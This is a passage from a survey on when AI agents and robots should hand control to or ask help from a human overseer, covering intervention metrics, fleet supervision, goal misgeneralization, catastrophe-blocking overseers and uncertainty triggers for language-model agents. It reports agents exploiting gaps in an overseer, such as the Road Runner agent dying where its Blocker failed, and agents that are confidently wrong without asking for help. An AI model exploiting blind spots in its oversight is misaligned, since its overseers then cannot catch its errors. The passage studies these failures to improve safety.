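Several recent studies report more than one measure of the load on the human. *I3L* (2026) separately reports the number of takeovers, the share of time under human control and the duration of control. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) also measures how often control returns to the agent after a person steps in. If control rarely returns, a low number of interventions may only mean that people finish the task themselves.

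The share of time that people are in control can also be misleading. *Mulligan* (2026) describes a method that directs a supervisor's help towards states where the robot performs poorly. In a nut-threading task, people were in control for a similar share of the time with this method and with the alternative. But relative to how often each robot failed in separate tests, the share was higher with Mulligan, probably because it targeted the difficult states.

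Taking over halfway can also be harder than doing the task from the start. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots and stepped in when they thought it necessary. For every participant, interventions were less efficient than full demonstrations, relative to the length of the best possible path. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. Although the robots did not ask for this help, the result casts some doubt on KnowNo's assumption that human answers are correct, and on the perfect experts used in many of the experiments.

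Questionnaires can capture some of the effort that these counts miss. *Easy-IIL* (2026) reports the share of human actions and Raw-TLX, an average of six ratings such as mental demand, time pressure and frustration. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) measures the seconds people spend on each prompt and their cognitive load. Time and load can differ, since a five-second answer that is easy when the person is free may be annoying when it interrupts a phone call.

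### More robots than people

The time a person spends answering requests and switching between them determines how many robots they can look after. Suppose each of the 575 requests in the earlier example takes five time steps to answer. One robot then needs 2,875 of every 10,000 steps of the person's time, and three robots need 8,625, which is just possible. If switching takes another five steps per request, a single robot needs 5,750 and the person can't manage two. Requests also arrive at irregular times, so some robots would have to wait even if the person had time to spare overall.

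A fleet of robots needs a way to decide which robot gets help first, as well as a threshold for each robot's uncertainty. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) ranks the robots at every step and assigns each free supervisor to the robot with the highest priority. The supervisor stays with that robot for a minimum time, which prevents constant switching.

Their own ranking gives priority to robots that have fallen or become stuck, then to those whose uncertainty is above a threshold, and then to those likely to get stuck soon. For an initial period, however, the supervisors leave fallen robots where they are, because a robot with a poor policy would soon fall again. They spend that time teaching the other robots, and all the robots share what they learn.

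To compare rankings, the researchers define the *return on human effort* for N robots and M people:

(M / N) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

This measure accounts for how long humans control the robots, but it can favour a fleet that completes few tasks. Suppose ten people supervise 100 robots. If the robots complete 1,000 tasks with 99 units of human time, they score 0.1 × 1,000 / (1 + 99) = 1. If they complete only 300 tasks with 9 units, they score 0.1 × 300 / (1 + 9) = 3. A delivery company might still prefer the first fleet, so evaluations need to report the number of completed tasks alongside the score.

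In simulations with 100 robots and ten programs acting as supervisors, the robots completed more tasks under the new ranking than under the alternatives in all three environments. The return on human effort was up to 8.8 times as high. The alternatives included ranking robots by uncertainty and then by whether they were stuck, and assigning help at random.

The advantage was small when two people supervised four real robot arms that pushed blocks. Hoque and colleagues suggest that uncertainty was a worse guide with real people, who were less consistent than the program that acted as supervisor in the simulations. A person may choose arbitrarily between two equally good pushes, which can leave the robot uncertain when it doesn't need help.

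Fleet-DAgger also assumes that all supervisors are equally skilled, always know what each robot is doing and can switch between robots instantly. Few researchers model the person in any detail. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviews 50 works on human-AI collaboration, and only ten of them include any uncertainty about the human, such as whether the person relies too much on the system or knows when to delegate.

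## When the agent is confident and wrong

Suppose in every building where the delivery robot trained, the recipient's door was at the far end of a corridor and had a blue mat outside. The robot could have earned its reward by looking for the mat or by driving to the end, and it learned to drive to the end. In the new wing, some doors with blue mats are halfway along the corridor. The robot drives past them without asking for help, because driving to the end always worked in training.

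Researchers call such a difference between training and deployment a *distribution shift*. The robot may not react to this one because of how its network processes an image. The network turns the camera image s into a list of internal numbers, its *features* φ(s), and computes Q-values or action probabilities from them. Training favours features that help the robot earn reward. The mat's position never affected the reward, so the network may have dropped it. A corridor with the mat halfway along, s′, then has the same features as an ordinary corridor s, and any uncertainty signal u computed from those features satisfies

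u(φ(s′)) = u(φ(s)).

This applies to policy entropy, return variance and disagreement between heads that share the features. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because the robot would also ask for help in every ordinary corridor.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) uses the term "confident failure" for an agent that never asks for help and delivers a plausible but wrong result. It puts most leading language-model agents in this group.

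### A coin in the wrong place

Trinh and colleagues studied a failure of this kind in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, and hitting a monster or running out of time earns nothing. The coin was always at the far right in the training levels but could be anywhere in the test levels. An agent trained this way tends to jump over the coin and keep going right. This is called *goal misgeneralization*, which means the agent has learned a goal that matches the intended one during training but not afterwards.

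The agent could ask for help at any step of a test level. The expert was a second program, trained on levels with the coin in random places, and it supplied one action per request. Trinh and colleagues ran each experiment on 1,000 levels and tried five measures of uncertainty, all based on the agent's action probabilities:

- the probability of the most likely action
- the probability of the action the agent actually picked
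- the raw scores behind each of those two probabilities, before the network rescales them to add up to 1 (this makes two measures)
- the entropy of all the probabilities.

With all five, the agent collected more coins than it did alone, even when it rarely asked for help, and the five did not differ significantly. But it made most of its requests at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and hardly ever asked when it came to the coin. The agent was used to running right, but in training the level had always ended at the wall, so standing there with no coin in reach was new to it.

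A delivery robot that ignores a mat and then asks for help at the wrong end of a corridor has lost a minute or two. If it had ignored the barrier around an open lift shaft, it would have fallen in before it could ask for help.

Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns to map the training observations into as small a sphere as possible, so that a new observation far from the centre counts as unusual. One version used the raw game image and did only slightly better than the action probabilities, perhaps because the coin takes up very few pixels. The other used the agent's own features and did better, but its requests for help were spread over the whole level and had no detectable connection with the coin.

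Asking at random beat all five action-based measures and roughly matched the anomaly detector. Timing probably explains much of this. Suppose help is useful only in the five steps before the agent jumps over the coin. An agent that asks at random on 20% of steps has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of asking at least once in those five steps. An agent that makes the same number of requests, but only at the wall, always asks too late.

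### What the features left out

To find out how well asking could work, Trinh and colleagues trained two comparison policies on test levels, with the expert available. Designers couldn't normally do this because they don't have the test levels in advance. The two policies took different inputs, but both only chose whether the agent or the expert should act at each step.

| Input to the comparison policy | Requests when the coin was present | Requests when it was absent |
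|---|---|---|
| Game image | 11.4% of steps | 0% |
| The agent's features | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% |

The policy that received the image called the expert when the coin appeared, while the policy that received the agent's features called the expert near ledges, where it had often found the coin during its own training. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, since the second policy may have learned to call near ledges because that worked well enough. Training a small network to locate the coin from the agent's features would be a more direct test, but Trinh and colleagues don't report one.

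Both comparison policies did far better than random requests, and even better than the expert playing alone. So the agent's features contained useful information about when to ask, even without the coin. The uncertainty measures couldn't capture it because nothing in the training levels linked ledges with a need for help.

### Would an ensemble have noticed?

The CoinRun results provide little evidence about the main epistemic triggers. All five measures come from a single policy, so they can't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, and Trinh and colleagues didn't test an ensemble.

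Whether an ensemble would have done better depends on what its members learned. "Reach the coin" and "run to the right" fit the training levels equally well. Suppose four of five members learned to run right and value jumping over the coin at 9, while the fifth learned to reach the coin and values the jump at 2. The variance is 7.84, so the agent would probably ask for help. If all five had learned to run right, they would all value the jump at 9 and the variance would be zero.

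Nothing in the training levels pushes any member towards the coin, so the second case seems quite likely if running right is easier to learn. Osband and colleagues' fixed random networks make accidental agreement less likely, and they might help a little here if they received the raw image. But moving the coin changes only a few pixels, and the anomaly detector that used raw images gained little from them. An ensemble of separate networks would still have a better chance than heads on a shared base.

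### Nineteen environments

Danesh and colleagues ran a much broader comparison with their benchmark, YRC-Bench (for "yield and request control"). They tested 23 methods of deciding when to hand control to an expert, which was always a program, and when to take it back. In total, they trained and evaluated more than 2,600 policies. The 19 environments were three grid worlds, 11 video games and five tasks for a simulated robot arm. The agent trained on an easier or different version of each test task, such as one with a smaller grid, simpler levels or objects with other shapes and colours.

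The designers of such an agent have to choose its threshold before it encounters the expert or the test tasks. Danesh and colleagues do this by training a weaker copy of the agent and letting it ask the fully trained agent for help on the ordinary training tasks. They then use the threshold that worked best there for the test. For the delivery robot, this would mean letting a version with a week's training ask for help from one that had trained for a year.

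Methods tuned this way performed better in 14 of the 19 environments. Tuning on the real test conditions improved the results very little, except in two games, one of them CoinRun. However, the researchers left out environments where they couldn't produce a suitably weak copy, so tuning this way may look more reliable than it is.

No method was best in more than three environments. Random requests, at a rate chosen in the rehearsal, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Measures based on the agent's action scores did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19, roughly the opposite of the CoinRun result. Danesh and colleagues suggest that simple measures are enough when the shift mainly affects how the agent has to behave, not how its surroundings look. But the simple measures had one of their clearest leads in the robot-arm tasks, which introduced new shapes and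 colours.

The anomaly detector may also have been tested unfairly. Danesh and colleagues left its settings at their defaults. Their appendix also describes the rule backwards, with the agent handing over when the anomaly score is *below* the threshold, which would mean asking for help in familiar states. This may be only a slip, since the main text states the rule correctly. If the program worked as the appendix describes, though, the ranking provides no evidence about novelty detection.

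To estimate an upper limit on performance, the researchers again trained policies on the test tasks with the expert present. These policies did substantially better than the best usable method in 10 of the 19 environments. The gap was largest with the robot arm. In the task of packing pairs of objects into boxes, even the worst upper-limit policy scored 0.83, compared with 0.73 for the best usable method. In the other four robot-arm tasks, the upper-limit policies scored at least 21% to 40% higher, depending on the task.

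In three environments, usable methods came close to the limit. In one of them, a grid with a strip of lava, the agent was confident on open ground and unsure at the lava's edge. The uncertain states were also the dangerous ones, and every uncertainty trigger relies on that overlap.

In 15 of the 19 environments, the upper-limit policies did better when they received the raw observations as well as the agent's internal numbers, which fits the CoinRun result. An agent trained only to do its task alone apparently doesn't develop features that make its need for help easy to detect. But YRC-Bench leaves open the same question as CoinRun, because none of its methods used an ensemble or separated epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

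### No missed catastrophes

An agent that sometimes misses a coin can still be useful, but in some settings a single mistake is unacceptable. For those settings, *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) argues that an algorithm that decides when to call a human must have no false negatives. Whenever a new kind of catastrophe is possible, the algorithm must either block the action or make sure that a human is watching.

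In their own system, a person first watched an agent constantly for about four and a half hours as it played Atari games, and blocked every action that would lead to an outcome the researchers had defined as catastrophic. A network called the Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and took over. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong, where the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders, where it was shooting one's own barriers.

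Road Runner was harder. The catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, usually by touching the coyote, but an agent that died at the right moment could replay part of the level and score more points. An early Blocker stopped most deaths until the agent had played about 16 million frames. The agent then learned to wait in the top right corner for the coyote to kill it. The corner looked different from the Blocker's examples, and the Blocker repeatedly let the agent die there.

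After the researchers corrected mistakes in the training labels, the rate fell from 0.002 deaths per frame to 0.0001, which is still one death every 10,000 frames.

A learning agent tries many actions and repeats whatever earns reward. If a dangerous action earns reward and the overseer misses it in some part of the environment, training will tend to lead the agent there. An uncertainty trigger could miss the action too. Each visit would also make the agent more familiar with that part of the environment, so an epistemic trigger would become less likely to fire.

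Saunders and colleagues also found that an agent can become dangerous again in familiar states. After mastering Pong, their agent still attempted the forbidden move about once in 80 games, and the Blocker had to stop it. As training continued, its probability of choosing the move in a catastrophic situation varied between one in a billion and three in ten. The attempts stopped only when the researchers switched off both learning and random choice of actions. They attribute the attempts to forgetting, because an agent that rarely tries the move has few recent examples of the penalty to learn from.

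Constant supervision avoids the problem of choosing when to ask, but it takes too much time. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed to train the Blocker.

For Pong, collecting the examples took 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per catastrophe × 120 catastrophes, or about 4.4 hours. There were only 166 observations per catastrophe because an untrained agent attempts catastrophes often. If the agent had already learned to avoid them in a similar game, there might be 100,000 observations per catastrophe, and the same 120 examples would take 111 days to collect. Saunders and colleagues therefore suggest calling the human only when the agent nears a dangerous or unfamiliar region, and they require that the algorithm never miss such a case.

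Even a small miss rate can make catastrophe likely if the agent faces danger often. Suppose a trigger catches 99% of dangerous moments and every miss leads to a catastrophe. Over 100 such moments, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. To keep that chance to 5%, designers would need a trigger that misses only about one dangerous moment in 2,000. To confirm that rate with 95% confidence, they would have to test it in about 6,000 independent dangerous situations without a miss. They can't collect those test cases in advance for new kinds of catastrophe.

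### A guarantee for an agent that asks

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, worked out conditions under which an agent can come close to this standard. Their agent faces T inputs, one per time step, and each time it either acts alone or asks an expert, who supplies the action. Let μₜ be the probability of getting through step t without a catastrophe. The probability of getting through the whole run is the product

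μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

*Regret* is the expert's product minus the agent's own. Plaut and colleagues want regret to approach zero as T grows, so that the agent is almost as safe as the expert over the whole of a long run. They also want the rate of requests for help to approach zero. The agent never observes the probabilities μₜ and learns only from the expert's answers.

It therefore needs some way to apply an answer to other inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that advice for one input is nearly as safe for a similar one:

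| μ(x, expert's action at x) − μ(x, expert's action at x′) | ≤ L × distance between x and x′

If L is 0.01 per metre, following advice that the expert gave two metres away adds at most two percentage points to the risk.

This assumption isn't enough. For example, a robot might walk a path divided into 10,000 short sections. In each section, keeping to one side, left or right, is safe, and keeping to the other carries an average catastrophe risk of 0.000025 per step. Knowing the safe side of one section doesn't help the robot guess the next. If it takes a million steps at random places on the path and asks for help 1,000 times, it never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections. It has to guess there and is wrong about half the time, so it takes about 450,000 slightly risky steps. Its chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000, while an expert who knows the safe side everywhere would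 be certain to survive. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any agent whose request rate approaches zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in this way.

The agent can succeed if it also knows that the expert follows one of a sufficiently simple set of policies. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs for which the set contains a policy for every possible combination of two actions. The rule "turn back if it is colder than some fixed temperature" has a VC dimension of 1, because no version of it turns back on the warmer of two days but not on the colder. If this number is finite and the environment can't concentrate on a few hand-picked inputs, the following method works:

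1. The agent gives each candidate policy a weight. On some randomly chosen steps it asks the expert, and then lowers the weights of the policies that would have acted differently.
2. On the remaining steps, it picks a policy at random according to the weights and looks up that policy's action.
3. It searches for the nearest earlier input at which the expert recommended the same action. If there is one within a set distance, the agent acts. Otherwise it asks.

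The weights keep the number of mistakes low, and the distance check limits how bad each one can be. Plaut and colleagues prove that the regret and the rate of help requests then both approach zero.

Unlike most of the triggers described earlier, the distance check treats a place as familiar only if the expert has given advice nearby. The agent's own experience does not count, even if the agent has crossed the ice a thousand times alone.

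*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extended the result to agents that also have to earn reward, in environments where some actions can't be undone and nobody resets the agent. The agent's average reward per step approaches the expert's, and the rate at which it asks for help still approaches zero. These results only compare the agent with the expert, so they don't guarantee safety if the expert is careless.

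However, the request rate can fall extremely slowly. Apart from constant factors, the bound on it shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. For a position on a map, n is 2, and the run must be 2⁶, or 64, times as long to halve the bound. With ten dimensions, it must be about four million times as long. The method also needs heavy computation and assumes the agent can observe the full state. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't ready for practical use.

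They also assume that the agent can measure the distance between states perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, something nobody has built. They argue that the agent only needs to know how far a state is from earlier ones, not how to describe it fully, but the distance measure must still reflect every difference that matters. If the delivery robot measures distance with its own features, a corridor with the mat halfway along is at distance zero from an ordinary one. Local generalization would then imply that driving to the end adds no risk, but driving to the end is wrong there, so the assumption fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

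The random requests in the first step would still reach the expert, because they don't depend on what the robot recognises. If the robot asks on a random 1% of steps and takes five steps to pass a mat, there is a 95% chance that it will ask beside a mat at least once in 60 passes. That may be soon enough if each pass only makes a parcel late, but not if the robot is failing to recognise the edge of a canal.

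## Language-model agents: asking the user or checking the world

Suppose a lecturer sends the delivery robot the message "Please take this parcel to Dr Smith." The university has two Dr Smiths, Anna and Ben, and the robot doesn't know where either of them works. The language model that plans the robot's steps can write back to the lecturer or use tools, which are programs it can call, such as a staff directory search.

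Researchers often classify uncertainty about which Dr Smith the lecturer means as aleatoric, because no amount of training data would resolve it. But the robot can resolve it by asking the lecturer one question. Uncertainty about the room number is epistemic, because the robot lacks a fact, but it can find the number in the directory without asking anyone. So the usual advice to ask a person when epistemic uncertainty is high can reverse when an agent is following a written instruction. In their survey of uncertainty in language-model agents, Lin and colleagues pair ambiguity with a question to the user, and missing knowledge with a search or a handover.

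*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) discusses an objection by Kirchhof and colleagues that the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" don't fit language-model agents at all. The same doubt is aleatoric if the agent has to act now and epistemic if it can ask first. As at the two look-alike junctions, who has the answer matters more than the label. If the lecturer is only passing on a parcel addressed to "Dr Smith", asking the lecturer won't help, and if the directory is out of date, the robot may have to try another source.

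An agent may be able to look up most of the information it is missing. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, sorted 19,022 steps at which an agent faced uncertainty in simulated customer-service conversations. A language model proposed the labels, and the researchers checked and corrected them. Only 10.9% of the steps concerned something the user had to supply, such as a preference between two flights. The other 89.1% concerned facts the agent could look up or work out, and in 645 of those steps it asked the user anyway. These proportions depend on the setting, though, because a customer-service agent can find an order number in the shop's database, while an agent writing a wedding speech has to ask what the user wants in it.

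### An ensemble of readings

The earlier entropy formula needs an ensemble, but a company usually deploys one language model. With only one model, the formula counts all the uncertainty as aleatoric, even if it comes from missing knowledge. Lin and colleagues describe several substitutes, such as training a set of small add-ons for the same model and comparing the results.

Li and colleagues keep the single model and vary its reading of the request instead. At each step, their method, PROUR, does the following:

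1. The language model writes five guesses at what the user wants, each without seeing the others.
2. For each guess, it proposes four possible next actions, such as a search for a particular name. A program discards invalid actions and merges the rest into one list.
3. The model scores every action on the list under every guess. This gives five probability distributions, p₁ to p₅, with average p̄.
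4. The program computes how much the distributions differ and how undecided each one is:

   difference between readings = H(p̄) − (1/5) Σ H(pₖ)

   indecision within a reading = (1/5) Σ H(pₖ)

5. If the first number is above 0.25, the agent asks the user. Otherwise, if the second is above 0.20, it checks the world. If neither is, it acts.

The table shows how this would work for the robot, with entropy in bits. (Natural logarithms give smaller numbers but the same decisions.)

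| Next action under the five readings | Between readings | Within a reading | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three go to Anna's room, two to Ben's | 0.97 | 0 | Ask the lecturer |
| All mean Anna, but are split evenly between two rooms | 0 | 1 | Check the directory |
| All are 99% sure of one room | 0 | 0.08 | Go |
| Three are split between two rooms for Anna, two between two rooms for Ben | 0.97 | 1 | Ask the lecturer |

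In the last case the robot needs both kinds of information. It asks the lecturer first because looking up Anna's room would be pointless if the parcel is for Ben.

The calculation is the same as for an ensemble of networks, but the names are swapped. In an ensemble, disagreement between networks is called epistemic. Li and colleagues call disagreement between readings aleatoric and use "epistemic" for the uncertainty that remains within a reading. They present these names as labels for the source of the missing information, not as a general definition. If the robot added the two numbers, as ASK does, the totals for the first two cases would be 0.97 and 1, and it couldn't tell whether to ask the lecturer or check the directory.

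With PROUR, the robot asks only about ambiguity that affects its next action. If both Dr Smiths work in the east building, the robot goes there under every reading, and the question can wait until it arrives. But the same model produces all five readings, so if it always interprets "Dr Smith" as Anna, the readings agree and the robot delivers Ben's parcel to her without asking. The second number can also be high when two actions are equally good, as in the open square, even though there is nothing to check.

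### Learning what to ask

After the agent chooses a source, a second, smaller language model writes the question. Questions about the world go to a verifier, a language model that can consult the rules, the conversation and read-only tools.

Li and colleagues trained the question writer by reinforcement learning. The reward is the increase in the log-probability that the question writer assigns to the correct target after seeing the answer. The target is the user's true goal when the question is for the user, and the next action in a reference solution when it is a check. The average reward rose from near zero to about 0.7 during training, meaning that an answer roughly doubled the typical probability of each word or word fragment in the target. This training requires tasks with known goals, which real conversations rarely provide.

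The evaluation of PROUR used τ-bench, in which an agent changes orders for a shop or bookings for an airline. A language model simulated the user, as in training. The table compares PROUR with two earlier methods and with partial versions of itself, on 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. Ask-before-Plan only asks the user, and VerifiAgent only checks. In the "prompted choice" version, a language model decides whether to ask, check or act without the entropy calculation.

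| Method | Success, shop | Success, airline | Questions to user | Checks | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 16.8% | 18.0% | – | – | 28.9 |
| Ask-before-Plan | 23.2% | 24.0% | 2.4 | – | 23.5 |
| VerifiAgent | 19.1% | 26.0% | – | 11.2 | 43.0 |
| PROUR, questions only | 24.3% | 26.0% | 2.0 | – | 23.2 |
| PROUR, checks only | 15.7% | 30.0% | – | 8.5 | 30.7 |
| Prompted choice | 23.5% | 28.0% | 3.3 | 3.5 | 23.4 |
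| PROUR | 27.0% | 29.3% | 2.2 | 4.8 | 21.3 |

PROUR had the highest average success rate over the two domains and needed the fewest steps, but its lead over the prompted choice amounts to about four shop tasks and less than one airline task. The quality of the agent's questions made a bigger difference. When an untrained model of the same size wrote the questions, with the same rule for choosing a source, the average success rate fell from 28.2% to 22.5%.

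The entropy calculation picked the right source more often than the prompted choice did. On 240 airline steps that the researchers had labelled by hand with a language model's help, PROUR's average F1 score was 0.74, compared with 0.54 for the prompted choice. F1 combines the share of real cases a method finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. The better choices evidently led to only slightly more completed tasks.

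The extra checks improved PROUR's success rate, but there is little sign that they reduced the burden on the user. PROUR asked 2.2 questions per task, about as many as the methods that could only ask the user. That count leaves out the confirmations that the shop's or airline's rules require, because PROUR treats those as ordinary actions.

The agents in the table used a small model with 8 billion parameters. PROUR also raised average success with a much stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 37.1% to 48.2%, so the benefit isn't limited to weak agents. But the thresholds may need retuning for a different model. When GLM-4-32B both carried out the tasks and estimated the uncertainty, success was 33.3% with the original thresholds and 37.0% with thresholds tuned for that model.

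Each choice of source takes about 30 calls to the language model, and a task took 697 seconds on average. Limiting the agent to 16 choices per task reduced the average time to 559 seconds, with a success rate of 29.4%. With a limit of four, the success rate fell to 25.8%.

### When the robot understands but can't do it

PROUR assumes that the agent can carry out an action once it knows which one to take. But a robot may know where a block should go and still be unable to fit it into the hole. This is also a lack of knowledge, but somebody has to take over or teach the robot the skill, because neither a clearer instruction nor a database will help.

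*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a robot arm that distinguishes this case from an ambiguous instruction. Before it moves, it samples ten possible movements from its policy. A learned simulator predicts the outcome of each, and a vision-language model describes the outcomes in words. The program merges identical descriptions and adds the option "none of the above".

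The vision-language model then gives each option a probability, and the robot keeps those above a threshold. Conformal prediction, the method behind KnowNo, sets the threshold so that the robot keeps every suitable option in at least 85% of scenarios. What happens next depends on which options remain:

- If one movement remains, the robot carries it out.
- If several options remain, it asks the user a question.
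- If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to correct its movement by hand, and learns from the correction.

A vision-language model tends to be overconfident when it rates the options directly. Suppose a user says, "Put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", and all ten movements lead to the right-hand hole. The model may choose that hole. Yuan and colleagues therefore have it list the user's possible intentions first and rate the options under each one. If it gives a 90% chance that the user is right-handed and a 10% chance of left-handed, "none of the above" gets 10%, because no movement would suit a left-handed user. The right-hand hole and "none of the above" both exceed a threshold of 8%, so the robot asks the user.

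In the cup task, the arm had to put a cup into a bin marked "clean" or "dirty", and half of the instructions were ambiguous, such as "move the cup to a bin". Yuan and colleagues compared their method with HG-DAgger, in which a person watches and takes over at will, and with Menda and colleagues' EnsembleDAgger, which uses disagreement between networks. The table shows the average share of steps in each attempt that counted as human intervention.

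| Task | Yuan and colleagues | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup into a bin | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Block into a hole | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Nut onto a peg (simulated) | 0.058 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

EnsembleDAgger probably asked so often because its networks can select different grips when several are good. The new method asks for physical help only when no sampled movement has a suitable outcome.

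These rates don't measure the person's time, because they count a clarifying question as a single step. If an attempt of 200 steps takes 20 seconds, a question that takes five seconds to answer uses as much time as 50 steps. If the robot asks one such question in half of its attempts, counting that time would raise a rate of 0.06 to about 0.18, slightly above EnsembleDAgger's 0.16. HG-DAgger's rate also understates the person's effort, because it leaves out the time they spend watching.

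The questions and corrections both seem to have helped. With ambiguous instructions in the cup task, success was 50% for an earlier method that always followed the model's choice, 65% with clarifying questions, and 80% after the robot had also learned from corrections. Each increase represents three more successes in 20 attempts. The method assumes that the simulator predicts outcomes correctly and that the descriptions are complete. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions are harder to meet in tasks that need precise contact.

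### Two scores in one reply

PROUR and the robot arm both run a model many times for each decision. Matsnev points out that this is often too slow and expensive for an agent with a long task, and that many commercial models don't provide the probabilities of the words they generate. The remaining option is to have the model include its uncertainty in its reply.

Earlier methods of this kind ask for one confidence score. A low score could mean that the shop sells forty similar shirts or that the user never mentioned a size, and only the missing size calls for a question. Matsnev therefore has the model give two scores at every step:

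- *Request uncertainty* is 0 if the instruction settles everything, 0.5 if it leaves open a choice about which the user probably has a preference, and 1 if critical details are missing.
- *Action confidence* is how sure the model is that its next action will bring it closer to the goal.

The model assigns the request score before it picks an action and must ask for clarification if the score is 0.5 or higher. Both scores stay in its record of the task so it can refer to them later.

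To test this, Matsnev removed details from half of the instructions in two sets of tasks. In an online shop, an instruction might omit a product's colour or material. In a simulated household, it might become "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asked about an incomplete instruction, a program revealed the full one, so the tests didn't depend on how well the agent worded its question.

The table averages results for five language models, with about 100 tasks for each model and method. Both comparison methods also let the agent ask for clarification. Accuracy is the share of tasks in which the agent correctly decided whether to ask. The last row is a calculation for an agent that always asks.

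| Method | Shop: F1 | Shop: accuracy | Household: F1 | Household: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score, not kept | 0.18 | 32% | 0.39 | 58% |
| One score, kept in the record | 0.21 | 29% | 0.50 | 63% |
| Two scores | 0.46 | 49% | 0.68 | 68% |
| Always ask | 0.67 | 50% | 0.67 | 50% |

The separate request score clearly improves on a single score, but in the shop the agents still did no better than chance at telling complete instructions from incomplete ones. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, asked about roughly a quarter of the incomplete instructions and more than four-fifths of the complete ones. This may be because a complete instruction lists so many details that no product seems to match, and the model mistakes a difficult search for an unclear request. In the household tasks, the two scores did help the agents distinguish the two kinds of instruction, but the agents were still wrong in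 about a third of cases.

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 also had a large effect, reducing the average F1 to 0.29 in the shop and 0.50 in the household. At 0.75, GPT-5.1 asked about fewer than 4% of the incomplete household instructions, down from 48%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 made little difference on average.

Stating more scores may also distract the model from its task. Across all models and five sets of tasks, average success was 28.6% with one score, 27.8% when the model kept that score in its record, and 27.0% with two. These differences are small enough to be chance, but GPT-5.1's success on simulated websites fell from 32.1% to 19.2%. Matsnev found that in some failed attempts the model spent much of its reasoning on whether the instruction was complete and little on the action.

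### Confidence late in a task

A stated score is useful as a trigger only if it changes when the agent gets into trouble. Lin and colleagues tested this by having agents estimate, at every step, the probability that they would complete the whole task. Some agents had up to six steps to answer questions by searching for articles, and others had up to 50 steps to do household tasks. The table shows the average stated probability minus the success rate, in percentage points, so a positive number means overconfidence.

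| Model | Task | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Questions | −10 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Questions | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Household | −12 | +42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Household | +30 | +83 |

All four models were more overconfident late in the task, though Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 steps because it usually finished sooner. A household attempt still running at step 41 of 50 is likely to fail, but the models' stated probabilities don't fall far enough to reflect this. An agent with a fixed threshold may therefore ask questions at the start and stop asking near the end, when it most needs help.

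A better model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 71.7% of questions correctly and Qwen2.5-32B answered 65.7%, but Gemini's stated probabilities were less accurate.

Lin and colleagues also compared the agent's stated probabilities of success with a formula that uses only the number of steps taken. In the household tasks with Qwen3.5-9B, the formula predicted success better than the agent did. With Gemini, the stated probabilities were better at ranking attempts by likelihood of success, but the formula gave more accurate percentages. So designers can't assume that an agent's stated confidence is more informative than the step count.

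Matsnev ran a similar check on GPT-5.1's action confidence in the household tasks. The product of the scores from every step, adjusted for the number of steps, predicted failures well. A randomly chosen success had a better combined score than a randomly chosen failure in 90% to 96% of comparisons, depending on the method. But with random numbers in place of the scores, the figure was still 92% to 94%, because failed attempts took longer and the combined score mostly reflected an attempt's length.

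Confidence in single actions also gave little warning of mistakes. At the first step that Lin and colleagues counted as an error, the household agents' average confidence in their action was 86% with Qwen3.5-9B and 84% with Llama-3.1-8B. After such an error, they completed only 10% and 8% of the tasks, respectively. A trigger based on low confidence would probably miss many of these errors.

Adjusting the stated probabilities afterwards helps less than it seems to. In the question task, Lin and colleagues fitted one correction to all the steps together, which reduced the average error from 0.125 to 0.028 but barely changed the overconfidence in late steps. The correction mainly fixed the early steps because there were more of them. A separate correction for late steps would need many recorded attempts that lasted that long.

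Designers can also require confirmation before certain actions, however confident the agent is. SABER, one of the methods that Li and colleagues tested on τ-bench, asks for the user's consent before any action that changes data, such as cancelling a booking. It raised average success from 17.4% to 20.9%, but the confirmations may not explain all of the gain, because SABER also prompts the agent to reconsider its actions and tidies its record of the conversation. The confirmations take up the user's time in every task that changes data, including those the agent would have handled correctly without asking.
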